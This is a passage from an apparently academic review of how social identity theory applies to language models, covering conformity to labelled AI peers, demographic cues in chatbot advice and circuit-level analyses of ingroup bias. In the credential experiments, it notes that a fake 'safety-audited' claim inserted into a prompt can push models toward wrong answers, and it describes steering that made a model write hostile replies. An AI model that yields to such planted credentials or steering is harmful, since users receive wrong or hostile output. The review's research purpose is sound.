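| Outgroup | None | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Outgroup | Ingroup | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| Outgroup | Outgroup | 8.3% | 5.3% |

When the models answered immediately, an outgroup member who gave the right answer made them more likely to follow their own group's wrong one, even though that member replaced one of the seven wrong peers. The same happened with a human among AI assistants, where conformity rose from 17.4 per cent with seven wrong AIs to 20.0 per cent with six wrong AIs and one correct human.

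An ally from the majority's own group made no significant difference. In one respect this counts against self-categorization theory, because a fellow member who disagrees should show that members are free to disagree. In another, the results fit the theory well. Turner and his colleagues hold that a category fits a situation when the differences between people line up with it. The labels match the answers perfectly if six Blue peers answer C and one Green peer answers B, but not if the lone dissenter is also Blue. Without reasoning, the ally changed conformity only when the labels and answers lined up.

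Most of the earlier experiments varied only whether an agent could see a label, so this is some of the better evidence that fit matters. But an ally from the other group also adds a second label to the list of answers, which could itself produce the effect. Having the lone Green peer give the same wrong answer as the Blue majority would show whether it does.

### Similar personas and conflicting answers

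*Truth or Tribe* gives an agent two peers who disagree. The agent has a persona, such as a software engineer who values logic. One peer has a similar persona and the other a dissimilar one. The researchers used a language model to write six variants of each persona, ranging from "completely unrelated" (0) to "almost same" (1). They called peers with a similarity of 0.6 or more the ingroup and those with 0.4 or less the outgroup.

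They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B on several sets of questions. In the main test, each peer recommends a different wrong answer, and the agent chooses between those two answers and the right one. Two truth deviation rates measure how often each peer misleads the agent:

ingroup rate = probability that the agent adopts the similar peer's wrong answer

outgroup rate = probability that the agent adopts the dissimilar peer's wrong answer

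Tribe Coefficient = ingroup rate − outgroup rate

For example, when the two peers were as different as possible, GPT-4o answered 52.8 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style test. Its coefficient was 20.8 points. It therefore adopted the similar peer's wrong answer about 34 per cent of the time and the dissimilar peer's about 13 per cent of the time.

The paper defines these rates only for questions the agent first answered correctly. However, the published percentages are consistent with the same number of trials for each of the three models, such as 23 for the most different peers on one set of science questions. Three different models are unlikely to have answered the same number correctly alone, so the results probably include questions the agents would have got wrong anyway. Siding with the similar peer on those questions does not reduce accuracy.

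Tests in which one peer is right are therefore more informative. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the peers were as different as possible.

| Model | Both peers wrong | Dissimilar peer right | Similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gained little or nothing when the dissimilar peer knew the answer, but gained a great deal when the similar peer did. Qwen3-8B benefited from either peer's help, but far more from the similar one's.

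The bias was smaller when the agent heard from only one peer. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer on MMLU-Pro in 38.3 per cent of trials when a similar peer gave it and 30.8 per cent when a dissimilar peer gave the same answer. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 75.5 and 72.6 per cent. In these trials, whether a peer had given an answer at all influenced the agent much more than who the peer was.

The researchers also compared 57 school and university subjects and found that GPT-4o's bias was strongest where its accuracy was lowest, with a correlation of −0.70. They suggest that the agent falls back on identity when a question is hard. Soffer and colleagues also found the most conformity on the hardest tasks. But part of the correlation arises because high accuracy limits how large the measured bias can be. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time can adopt wrong answers in at most 5 per cent of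 trials, so its bias coefficient cannot exceed 5 points.

### Similarity or membership?

*Truth or Tribe* cannot isolate the effect of group identity, because similar personas share skills and values as well as group membership. In the paper's sample prompt, an engineer hears from a data scientist who emphasises analytical thinking and an artist who values intuition over technical analysis. On a technical question, the engineer has good reason to trust the data scientist regardless of group loyalty.

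The effects of expertise should partly cancel out over many personas, since an artist's similar peer will often be another artist, but the effects of shared values and ways of thinking would not. An agent playing someone who distrusts intuition has a reason to discount an intuitive person's answer, just as the agents in Borah and colleagues' study preferred partners who shared their beliefs.

The prompts also never mention groups. The researchers drew the line between ingroup and outgroup at a point on a similarity scale that the agent did not see. If membership mattered, some bias should appear as soon as the two peers fall on opposite sides of that line. On MMLU-Pro, when the similar peer was at 0.6 and the dissimilar one at 0.4, the coefficients were only 4.3 points for GPT-4o, 1.0 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.0 for Qwen3-8B. They generally rose with the distance between the two personas, reaching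 20 to 36 points at the maximum distance.

A preference for similar people would also produce this gradual increase. Billig and Tajfel tried to rule out that explanation for minimal groups. But similarity can also lead people to form categories, as Spears notes, so the agents may have sorted their peers into groups as the differences grew. A researcher could test this by assigning the similar peer to Group Green and the dissimilar one to the agent's own Group Blue. A preference for the dissimilar peer would then be evidence of group identity.

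The paper's masking test replaces the peers' descriptions with "Anonymous Agent 1" and "Anonymous Agent 2", while the agent keeps its own persona. The coefficient moved close to zero, which the researchers take as confirmation that identity cues cause the bias. But masking removes shared interests, expertise and values along with any sign of membership, so the agent had no way to favour the similar peer, as in Lee's hidden condition. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of group membership from the effect of these other similarities.

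### Reasoning, instructions and independent answers

Asking a model to reason before it answers reduces errors in the kinds of task both studies used, but does not always reduce the bias behind them. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, reasoning halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. With reasoning, conformity to an ingroup or outgroup majority did not differ significantly from that baseline on average, and the researchers conclude that reasoning neutralises the bias.

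Reasoning before answering reduced the gap between how often models followed an ingroup majority and how often they followed an outgroup majority from 9.1 percentage points to 2.4, but did not eliminate it. Models that reasoned first followed the ingroup majority in 8.1 per cent of trials and the outgroup majority in 5.6 per cent, a difference too consistent across models to attribute to chance.

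Reasoning also stopped a correct outgroup ally from backfiring on average. A human ally instead reduced conformity to the AI majority from 8.1 to 6.9 per cent. An ingroup ally still made models less likely to follow an outgroup majority, but here that led them to the right answer.

However, Soffer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qu, Fu and Hu in which reasoning also made models less willing to accept a correct consensus. They add that developers often limit reasoning to save money. They tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to newer models that reason by default.

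*Truth or Tribe* tested three remedies that change only the prompt, using GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro:

- The identity-blind instruction tells the agent to keep its persona but judge each answer on "its factual correctness, not on who said it".
- Structured counterfactual reasoning has the agent list reasons why each peer might be wrong, then reasons why each might be right, before deciding.
- The heterogeneous perspective ensemble has the agent write the views of an imaginary logician and an imaginary sceptic, then weigh them alongside the peers' answers.

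The identity-blind instruction reduced the Tribe Coefficient most, followed by counterfactual reasoning and then the ensemble, and all three reductions were substantial. In the experiments by Lehr and by Dong, by contrast, general instructions to be unbiased changed little. The identity-blind instruction may work better because it specifies which cue to ignore and gives the agent another standard to use, but a test of one model on one set of questions is not enough to establish that.

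A lower coefficient does not necessarily mean better answers. An agent that adopted each peer's wrong answer a quarter of the time would have a coefficient of zero and still be wrong on half the questions. Developers who use these remedies also need to check accuracy.

Another option is to tell models which peers are reliable. Soffer and colleagues tried this by describing some peers as safety-audited or safety-aligned and others as lacking that credential. They also varied whether the model itself had that credential.

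| Model's own status | Credentialed majority | Uncredentialed majority |
|---|---|---|
| Credentialed | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Uncredentialed | 18.9% | 11.8% |

Averaged over the two rows, conformity rose by about 14 points when the majority had a credential and by about 7 when it shared the model's status. The credential had the larger effect, but membership still mattered. Passing a safety audit does not show that a system knows science, so the credential was a poor reason to trust an answer. Anyone able to add such a claim to a prompt could use it to spread a wrong answer.

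Soffer and colleagues recommend that each agent commit to an answer before seeing any others. In their experiment, this would have prevented every error they counted, because they scored only questions the model had already answered correctly alone. On harder questions, a model that never revised its answer would lose the benefit of peers who know more. They therefore suggest letting agents discuss their answers afterwards and weighing each answer by the evidence for it. The peers in both studies gave answers without evidence, so neither study shows how much a group label would matter if peers also gave good arguments.

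## Cues about the user's group

Most chatbot users don't assign the model a group. They ask for advice and incidentally reveal something about themselves through a name, a way of writing or an earlier conversation. A model that gives some groups worse advice than others can do harm, but social identity theory applies less directly here because the model has no ingroup to favour.

If a model recommends lower salaries to Black users than to White users, it may be applying a stereotype, or it may be personalizing its answer, which means adjusting it to the user's inferred preferences.

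Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, tried to separate stereotyping from personalisation by asking seven chatbots to recommend universities and neighbourhoods. Some requests included a phrase such as "keep in mind, I am Black", which suggests that the user wants race to count. Others only hinted at race, by using dialect or mentioning an activity or organisation associated with a racial group. Explicit statements caused the largest shift towards places with more people of the user's race. Mentions of activities and organisations also shifted the recommendations, although those users had not asked for this, while dialect had little effect.

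Requests with no cue received much the same recommendations as those from White users. The models may treat American users as White by default, which is a simpler explanation than that the models identify as White.

Treating everyone alike is not always right either. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher, 2026) gives the example of a model that helps assess a child for autism or ADHD. Gender affects how children express distress and how clinicians interpret it, so a model that ignores gender may miss the same cases clinicians have missed. Unequal answers are therefore clear evidence of bias only when the user's group should make no difference to the answer.

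### Travel advice and the missing ingroup

Ren, Xu and colleagues (2024) based their study of travel advice, *Whose Journey Matters?*, on social identity theory. They had Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Llama 3 plan attractions, accommodation or meals for a solo traveller. Each request stated the traveller's ethnicity and gender, along with randomly chosen details such as age, income, budget and destination. Each model answered 2,000 requests.

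The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict the traveller's group from the words in the answer. Its accuracy was 50.1 per cent for four ethnic groups, compared with 25 per cent by chance, and 60.8 per cent for three gender groups, compared with 33.3 per cent by chance. Distinctive words included "soul" and "Harlem" for African Americans, "Chinatown" and "sushi" for Asians, "tacos" for Hispanics and "shopping" for women.

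These figures probably overstate how much the advice itself differed. Ren and colleagues masked ethnicity and gender in the answers, but the most distinctive words still included "black", "female" and "gentleman", so the classifier could partly identify travellers from how the model addressed them.

The models also invented some details more often for particular groups. They described Ben Caldwell, who founded an arts centre in Los Angeles, as a restaurant 73 times, always in answers to African Americans. Of 106 stray mentions of "2019", 95 were in answers to gender minorities. But the researchers found these errors while examining the words most distinctive of each group, so any error they found was likely to be concentrated in one group. Comparing overall error rates would require a random sample of answers.

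Social identity theory contributed little to this study. Ren and colleagues argue that people favour their own groups and that models learn from what people write, so models will show identity bias. But any theory in which models pick up stereotypes from text predicts the same thing. The assistant had no ethnicity or gender, so no traveller could belong to its group, and the researchers didn't measure whether any group got better plans. Sending African Americans to Harlem and Asians to Chinatown is stereotyping, or perhaps personalization, since the travellers listed their ethnicity among the details for the plan. A test of the theory would give the assistant one of these identities and check whether travellers who shared it got better plans.

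### Four ways to signal the same group

Ren and colleagues used only explicit statements. Other researchers use only names or only dialect, and often assume that the choice doesn't affect their conclusions. In January 2026, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (also titled *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*) by comparing explicit statements, names, African American dialect and conversation histories. The explicit statements and the names appeared as notes in the model's memory, and the names came from three published lists. In the dialect version, which a native speaker checked, "I have had tremors for a week" became "I been having tremors for a week". The conversation histories came from two public collections of exchanges between chatbots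 and people whose race and gender were recorded.

Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 answered users who asked whether to seek medical care for a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether something that had happened to them was illegal. A doctor had confirmed that the medical answers should not depend on race or gender.

For each question, the researchers measured how much a cue changed the answer, then correlated these changes between cues. Different lists of names changed the answers in nearly the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was 0.84 between names and explicit statements, about 0.7 between conversation histories and other cues, and only 0.49 between dialect and other cues.

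Changing the group while keeping the same kind of cue made much less difference. The changes for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98. This doesn't rule out bias, because a constant gap between the groups doesn't affect a correlation. If a model recommended $1,000 less to every Black user, the correlation would be the same.

The table gives the average outcome for Black users divided by the average outcome for White users, so 1 means equal treatment. The outcome is the recommended salary or, for medical and legal questions, the share of "yes" answers. The last column counts the cues that lead to a different conclusion from the most common one for that model and task.

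| Task | Model | Lowest ratio for any cue | Highest ratio for any cue | Cues that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-5.2 | 0.993 | 1.077 | 5 of 8 |
| Medical | Llama 3.1 | 0.983 | 1.025 | 1 of 8 |
| Medical | OLMo 2 | 1.001 | 1.075 | 0 of 8 |
| Legal | GPT-5.2 | 0.959 | 1.024 | 3 of 7 |
| Legal | Llama 3.1 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 1 of 8 |
| Legal | OLMo 2 | 0.984 | 1.063 | 5 of 8 |
| Salary | GPT-5.2 | 0.999 | 1.018 | 3 of 8 |
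| Salary | Llama 3.1 | 0.994 | 1.015 | 1 of 8 |
| Salary | OLMo 2 | 0.920 | 1.006 | 4 of 8 |

In eight of the nine rows, the direction of the gap depended on the cue. Overall, about a third of the conclusions from single cues differed from the most common one. The results for gender were similar, with the gap reversing in eight of nine cases.

Many of these reversals are slight, though. In Llama's legal advice, the highest ratio rounds to 1.000, so Black users are either worse off or treated about equally, depending on the cue. Only three rows have gaps of more than 1 per cent in both directions. One is GPT-5.2's legal advice, where the model answered "yes" 4.1 per cent less often for Black users with one cue and 2.4 per cent more often with another.

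Weeber and colleagues also found that conclusions depend on the cue. They tested 24 combinations, each pairing a task with age, gender or race. Groups differed significantly in one combination when the cue was a name in the system prompt, in nine when it was a real conversation history, and in 20 when it was an explicit statement in the user's message. They suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement as a request for personalization, even when the information is irrelevant to the question.

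### Whether the model recognises the group

Tonneau and colleagues propose two reasons why different cues give different results. One is that some cues signal race to a model much more strongly than others. To measure this, they gave the models the same prompts and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or Unknown. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

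| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Names (Rosenman list) | 11.2% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Names (Elder and Hayes list) | 4.7% | 0.0% | 8.6% |
| Names (Tzioumis list) | 4.7% | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| Conversations (Community Alignment) | 0.13% | 0.0% | 0.20% |
| Conversations (PRISM) | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.23% |

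All three models usually failed to identify Black users as Black unless the prompt stated their race. OLMo 2 almost never identified them from an implicit cue, defaulting to White or, in some cases, Unknown.

A group can become salient to a model only if the model connects the cue with the group. If OLMo 2 gives the same advice to users with typically Black and typically White names, race may not affect its advice, or the names may have failed to signal race. In the second case, the manipulation, meaning the change the researcher made to create the condition under study, did not work. The result is still good news for users with those names, but it does not show how the model would treat someone it had identified as Black.

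The classification test may also miss weaker signals. An unsure model was instructed to choose the race that was more plausible given language patterns across the US population. Most Americans are White, so a model could connect a name with Black people and still answer "White". Suppose a name raised the model's estimate that the user is Black from 12 to 40 per cent. If the model assigned the other 60 per cent to White, "White" would still be its best guess every time, and the name would score zero.

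GPT-5.2 identified Black users about four times as often from the Rosenman list of names as from the Elder and Hayes list, but across the models all three lists changed the advice in almost the same way. Much of the change may therefore have come from adding a note with a name in it, whatever race the name suggested.

### What else comes with the cue

The other proposed reason is that cues bring different language into the prompt. Tonneau and colleagues measured reading level with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the years of schooling needed to read a text. Conversation histories raised the reading level by about five grades, and dialect lowered it by 0.65 of a grade. The kind of cue accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in reading level.

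They then estimated the separate effects of reading level, the race the cue was meant to signal and the race the model inferred. For Llama, inferring that the user was Black raised the chance of recommending a doctor's visit by 5.0 percentage points, while the intended race raised it by only 0.4. For GPT-5.2, the inference raised the recommended salary by $1,239, and the intended race raised it by $238. Reading level had a separate effect in every task.

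Inferred race had no clear effect on GPT-5.2's medical or legal advice, so the pattern was not universal. OLMo 2's results are hard to interpret. The model answered "Black" almost only after explicit statements, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of its inference from the effect of the statement.

Conversation histories also differ in topic. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about salary, health, law, benefits and politics to real conversations. Statistically significant gaps in recommended salary between groups never exceeded $571, whereas recommendations could differ by $20,000 between two individual conversations. Topic was generally the best predictor of the advice. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job searches.

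Younger users discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. This could have happened without the model inferring anyone's age. A gap between groups therefore does not prove that the model inferred group membership. If there is no gap, the model may have failed to infer membership rather than inferred it and treated the groups equally.

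### Adding a manipulation check

Experiments on people often include a manipulation check, which tests whether participants noticed what the researcher changed. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), a study of chatbots that write in the language of particular social groups, participants judged whether the chatbot used the intended group's language accurately.

A study of language models could add a similar check. The researcher would show the model each prompt in a separate conversation, so that the question cannot affect the advice, and ask it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the user is to be Black. The score would be the percentage of matching pairs in which the prompt with a Black cue gets a higher rating than the one with a White cue, with ties counting as half. A score near 50 per cent would mean that the ratings do not distinguish the groups, and 100 per cent that they always do. This method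 would detect the shift from 12 to 40 per cent that a single best guess misses.

The study should also include an explicit statement of the user's group, as a strong cue for comparison. It should include a neutral note of similar length to measure the effect of adding any note at all.

| | Advice differs between groups | Advice does not differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model distinguishes the groups | The group may affect the advice, if topic, length and reading level are matched | The group probably has little effect on this task |
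| Model does not distinguish them | Something else in the prompt probably explains the gap | The manipulation may have failed |

Researchers can also test cues before the main study. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) describes a pilot that compared five ways to embed a user's demographics in a prompt by how consistently each left demographic traces in the output. A pilot like this can prevent a failed manipulation. But if researchers keep only the cues that change the outcome they plan to study, they will overestimate how much bias ordinary users face.

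Passing the check would show that the model can recognise a group when asked, but not that the group is salient while the model gives advice. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions in Gemma 2 9B without harming its ability to recognise the demographics of names, which suggests that recognising a group and stereotyping it are partly separate processes. A model that fails the check may still hold information about a group that its answers do not reveal, since *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that behavioural tests underestimate the demographic associations inside models.

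## What the model's internal computation shows

In October 2026, Prama and colleagues searched four models for the internal connections behind the difference in tone between text about "we" and text about "they". If favouring an ingroup and disparaging an outgroup used different connections, that would fit the view that the two biases are distinct.

### Edge attribution patching

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position. Later components take the output of earlier ones as input, and each of these connections is called an edge. Prama and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small and 542,257 in Llama-3 8B.

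Researchers can test an edge by activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as three runs of the model. The first run uses the original prompt, and the second uses an altered prompt that lacks the feature of interest. The third uses the original prompt, but the researcher replaces one internal signal with its value from the second run. If the output changes, that signal carried some of the information missing from the altered prompt.

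Testing half a million edges one at a time would take too long. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

estimated effect = | slope × (original signal − altered signal) |

The slope is the rate at which the output score changes for a small change in the signal. If the signal differs by 0.5 between the two prompts and the slope is 0.04, the estimated effect is 0.02. Real signals are long lists of numbers, so the method multiplies each number's difference by its slope and adds the results. Chandna, Bashir and Sen explain in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) that this needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the slopes.

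The shortcut assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in the signal. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the shortcut can go wrong because later layers do not respond proportionally. Its rankings of edges are therefore approximate.

### What the study measured

The 660 prompts combine the study's 165 identities with four openings: "We are so", "People like us are so", "We tend to" and "We deserve". For each prompt, the researchers looked at the model's most probable next words and calculated

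score = total probability of positive words − total probability of negative words

Positive words have happiness ratings above 6 on the 1-to-9 scale, and negative words have ratings below 4. If positive words have a total probability of 0.35 and negative words 0.10, the score is 0.25.

To alter their prompts, the researchers mainly replaced the group name with "abc" rather than changing "we" to "they", because a small set of edges could then usually reproduce the score more closely. To find the ingroup edges, they compared "Consider yourself liberals. We are so" with "Consider yourself abc. We are so". To find the outgroup edges, they made the same comparison with "They are so" in place of "We are so".

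Both prompts in each pair use the same pronoun, so the top-ranked edges reflect the effect of naming liberals rather than the effect of changing "we" to "they".

The outgroup scores are also puzzling. The researchers generated 30-token continuations from 75 pairs of prompts per model, and the table shows the average tone of these continuations and the next-word scores.

| Model | Next word, "we" | Next word, "they" | Continuation, "we" | Continuation, "they" |
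|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.277 | 0.293 | 0.227 | 0.168 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 | 0.289 | 0.223 | 0.166 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 | 0.246 | 0.228 | 0.119 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 | 0.267 | 0.222 | 0.165 |

According to the paper, a higher score means a more positive completion. By that definition, the printed scores mean that all four models were more positive after "they" than after "we", which is the opposite of the bias under study.

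The researchers may have reversed this score's sign for outgroup prompts without saying so, but that alone cannot explain the numbers. The paper gives the total probability of positive words after "they" in GPT-2 Small as 0.385. If the probability of negative words were 0.293 higher, it would be 0.678, and the two would add up to more than 1.

Reversing the sign of both measures would avoid this problem, but the outgroup scores would then disagree with two standard tests of stereotyping. Models with lower outgroup scores show more stereotyping on those tests, and Prama and colleagues count this as agreement because they take a lower score to mean more negativity.

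The longer continuations show the expected bias, with a significant gap in every model. The method uses absolute values, so the sign does not affect how edges are ranked. But until the signs are explained, it is unclear whether the edges labelled "outgroup negativity" have anything to do with negativity.

### How concentrated the signal is

Prama and colleagues conclude that a small share of edges, mostly in the middle and later layers, carries most of the signal. When they removed the top 5 per cent of edges, the attribution score fell by at least 90 per cent in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3 8B.

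Their other tests show less concentration. When they kept only the 30 highest-ranked edges, the ingroup score in GPT-2 Small differed from its original 0.277 by 0.168. Assuming the score fell in each model, those edges reproduced about 39 per cent of the original score in GPT-2 Small, 14 per cent in GPT-2 Large, 19 per cent in Llama-2 and 36 per cent in Llama-3. These shares are large for 30 edges out of many thousands, but all are less than half of the original score.

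The researchers also replaced the signals on the top 1 per cent of edges with those from the altered prompts, then did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen active edges. They measured the effect on the bias score and on two measures of general language ability, HellaSwag and perplexity. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and is roughly the number of options it is choosing between at each step.

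| Model | Edges patched | Fall in bias score | Fall in HellaSwag | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Top 1% | 3.2% | 7.0% | 440 |
| GPT-2 Small | Random | 1.6% | 5.5% | 1,576,099 |
| GPT-2 Large | Top 1% | 14.8% | 23.7% | 2,020 |
| GPT-2 Large | Random | 5.7% | 29.0% | 1,536,265 |
| Llama-2 7B | Top 1% | 26.4% | 64.2% | 6,256 |
| Llama-2 7B | Random | 6.3% | 65.6% | 8,023 |
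| Llama-3 8B | Top 1% | 35.6% | 54.0% | 101,349 |
| Llama-3 8B | Random | 9.9% | 50.4% | 303,301 |

Patching the top-ranked edges reduced the bias score by 3 to 36 per cent, compared with 2 to 10 per cent for random edges, so the method finds edges that affect the score more than random ones. But patching ten times as many edges barely reduced the score further in either Llama model, so most of the measured bias remained. The paper does not explain why the attribution score fell so much more than the bias score.

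### Entanglement with general ability

Patching also badly damaged the models' ability to predict text. Patching the top edges raised Llama-3's perplexity close to 128,256, the level of a model that guesses at random among the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. A model this damaged may have a lower bias score simply because it no longer predicts sensible words, and Prama and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the reduction.

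The researchers conclude that the bias is functionally entangled with general language processing. Their results show that a developer could not remove the bias this way and still have a usable model, but not that the bias edges are especially important for language. Patching random edges lowered HellaSwag scores about as much and raised perplexity more in all twelve comparisons. These models seem unable to tolerate having 1 per cent of their active edges patched, whichever edges are chosen.

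The same problem arises in tasks unrelated to bias. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the circuits, or sets of components, that five models used for six tasks, including addition and science questions. With one common method of finding circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to a task but varied greatly from one example to the next.

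### Are there separate pathways for "we" and "they"?

The result most relevant to social identity theory is the overlap between the edges used for "we" prompts and those used for "they" prompts. Prama and colleagues compared the 300 highest-ranked edges for each. The two sets shared 76 per cent of their edges in GPT-2 Small, 69 per cent in GPT-2 Large, 51 per cent in Llama-2 and 33 per cent in Llama-3. Two random sets would share less than 1 per cent.

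Partly separate pathways would fit Brewer's argument that attachment to an ingroup does not require hostility to an outgroup. But low overlap between circuits is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models doing the same copying task with words of different frequency. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common words, but edges found with one kind of word also worked for the others. They call this phantom specialization. Even repeated searches with words of similar frequency found different circuits that did the same job.

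Prama and colleagues' random baseline shows that the overlap between the top edges for "we" and "they" prompts is greater than chance, but not how much overlap to expect when the mechanism is the same. To find out, they could split the "we" prompts into two halves and compare the top edges from each. If the halves also shared only about 33 per cent in Llama-3, the difference between "we" and "they" would be little evidence of separate mechanisms. They could also patch the ingroup edges while the model completes "they" prompts. If the pathways are separate, this should affect those completions much less than it affects completions of "we" prompts.

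The edges also change when a model is trained further. After training on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test prompts, Llama-2 kept 2 per cent of its top ingroup edges, while GPT-2 Small kept 92 per cent. Ingroup-outgroup neutralization, which is meant to reduce the bias, left 98 per cent of the top edges in place in GPT-2 Small and none of the top ingroup edges in Llama-3. The location of the top edges is therefore a poor indicator of how biased a model is.

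Chandna and colleagues had already found similar patterns with prompts such as "Afghan people are so", which don't contain "we" or assign the model an identity. In GPT-2 and Llama-2, the edges (connections between model components) behind nationality and gender bias were concentrated in a few layers, changed with unrelated training and overlapped with those used for other language tasks. These properties seem common to several kinds of bias rather than specific to bias between ingroups and outgroups.

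None of this shows that a model represents itself as a member of a group, and Prama and colleagues do not claim that it does. The four models they studied are also small and old, and the newest and largest, Llama-3 8B, dates from 2024. Prama and colleagues warn against treating the falling overlap as a general effect of size, because the models also differ in design and training data.

### What "us" means under a political persona

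*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, November 2026) comes closer to the question of membership. It examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents words when told to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. The researchers used pairs of opposites to find directions in this space, such as from "bad" to "good" or from "them" to "us". They then measured how closely two directions line up on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means they are unrelated.

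With no persona, the liberal direction was almost unrelated to "us" and "good". With the liberal persona, its alignment was 0.52 with "us" and 0.39 with "good". With the conservative persona, these figures were −0.48 and −0.47, so "conservative" was aligned with "us" and "good" instead. Seven other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

Self-categorization theory would predict this if the persona made the model treat a party as its own group, but a model that was only imitating partisans would need the same associations. The persona also changed much more than which party counted as "us". For example, "hard" was aligned with "good" under the conservative persona but almost unrelated to it under the liberal one.

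To see whether these changes matched real partisan language, Kozlowski and colleagues trained simple word-association models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the liberal and conservative associations correlated at 0.64 with the differences between the personas, averaged over the eight language models. The simple models only record which words occur in similar contexts and have no party identity. Much of the persona's effect can therefore be explained by what models learn from partisan text.

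A minimal group would be a better test. A model might align "Blue" with "us" and "good" when told that it belongs to Blue, and align "Gold" with them instead when told that it belongs to Gold. If so, it could not have copied those associations from what Blues and Golds write, but it could still have learned that people generally speak well of their own group.

Abdurahman and colleagues used minimal groups, but they looked for internal signs of threat and hostility rather than group membership. They recorded a model's internal activity as it followed instructions to respond to an outgroup member either with or without hostility, and calculated the average difference between the two conditions. Adding this difference to the model's activity in new scenes raised the rated hostility of its responses from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. The method made the model write hostile responses, but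 the hostility need not involve any attachment to a group.

The activity patterns produced by statements about threats had much smaller effects. Adding the pattern for a threat to the group's values raised hostility by 0.78 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for a material threat. But material threats had the stronger effect in the full simulations, so these internal measurements may not predict how agents behave over a longer interaction.

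### Group information a model may not use

Models also represent the group memberships of the people they read about or imitate. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to identify the author's party for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, and it was right 64.4 per cent of the time. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity did much better. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, it would correctly tell which was which about 94 per cent of the time.

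Tam then changed the model's activity along the direction the classifier had found. When Tam pushed the activity one way, the model continued "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy "more equitable", and when Tam pushed it the other way, the model called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers". The direction affects what the model writes, but it represents the politics of a text rather than the model's own membership in a party.

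Other group information has little effect on the output. Robbani's *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared how Mistral-7B represents 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, with how those groups answered real surveys. Groups with similar opinions had similar representations in some parts of the model, with correlations of up to 0.63. But replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted survey answers by less than 2 per cent of their average error.

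A model can therefore represent a group well without that group being salient in Turner's sense, which requires the group to guide behaviour. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) makes a similar distinction for race and ethnicity. It found that models represent these through several separate features, such as explicit labels and associated places or languages, and that bias depends on how a model uses those features in a particular task. The researchers changed that use without erasing what the model had learned about the groups.

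## Whether a theory about people can explain a model's text

Language models often favour the group a prompt assigns them to, as social identity theory says people do. Some researchers consider a theory good enough for testing models if it predicts their outputs. Others object that social identity theory explains behaviour by a self-concept and a motive, so a model that has neither must be producing the same text for another reason.

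### Prediction and explanation

One argument for using social identity theory to predict model behaviour is that it has helped researchers find effects few people would have thought to look for. Tajfel's work suggested testing whether a model trusts an answer more because it comes from Group Blue, and the label did change the answers. An auditor who learns that an agent gives less help to Group Gold can act on that without knowing the cause. The theory also doesn't depend on any particular group, so one test design can cover parties, genders and colours. Dong and colleagues call their method "a unified lens" for societal biases, though they tried it only on politics and gender.

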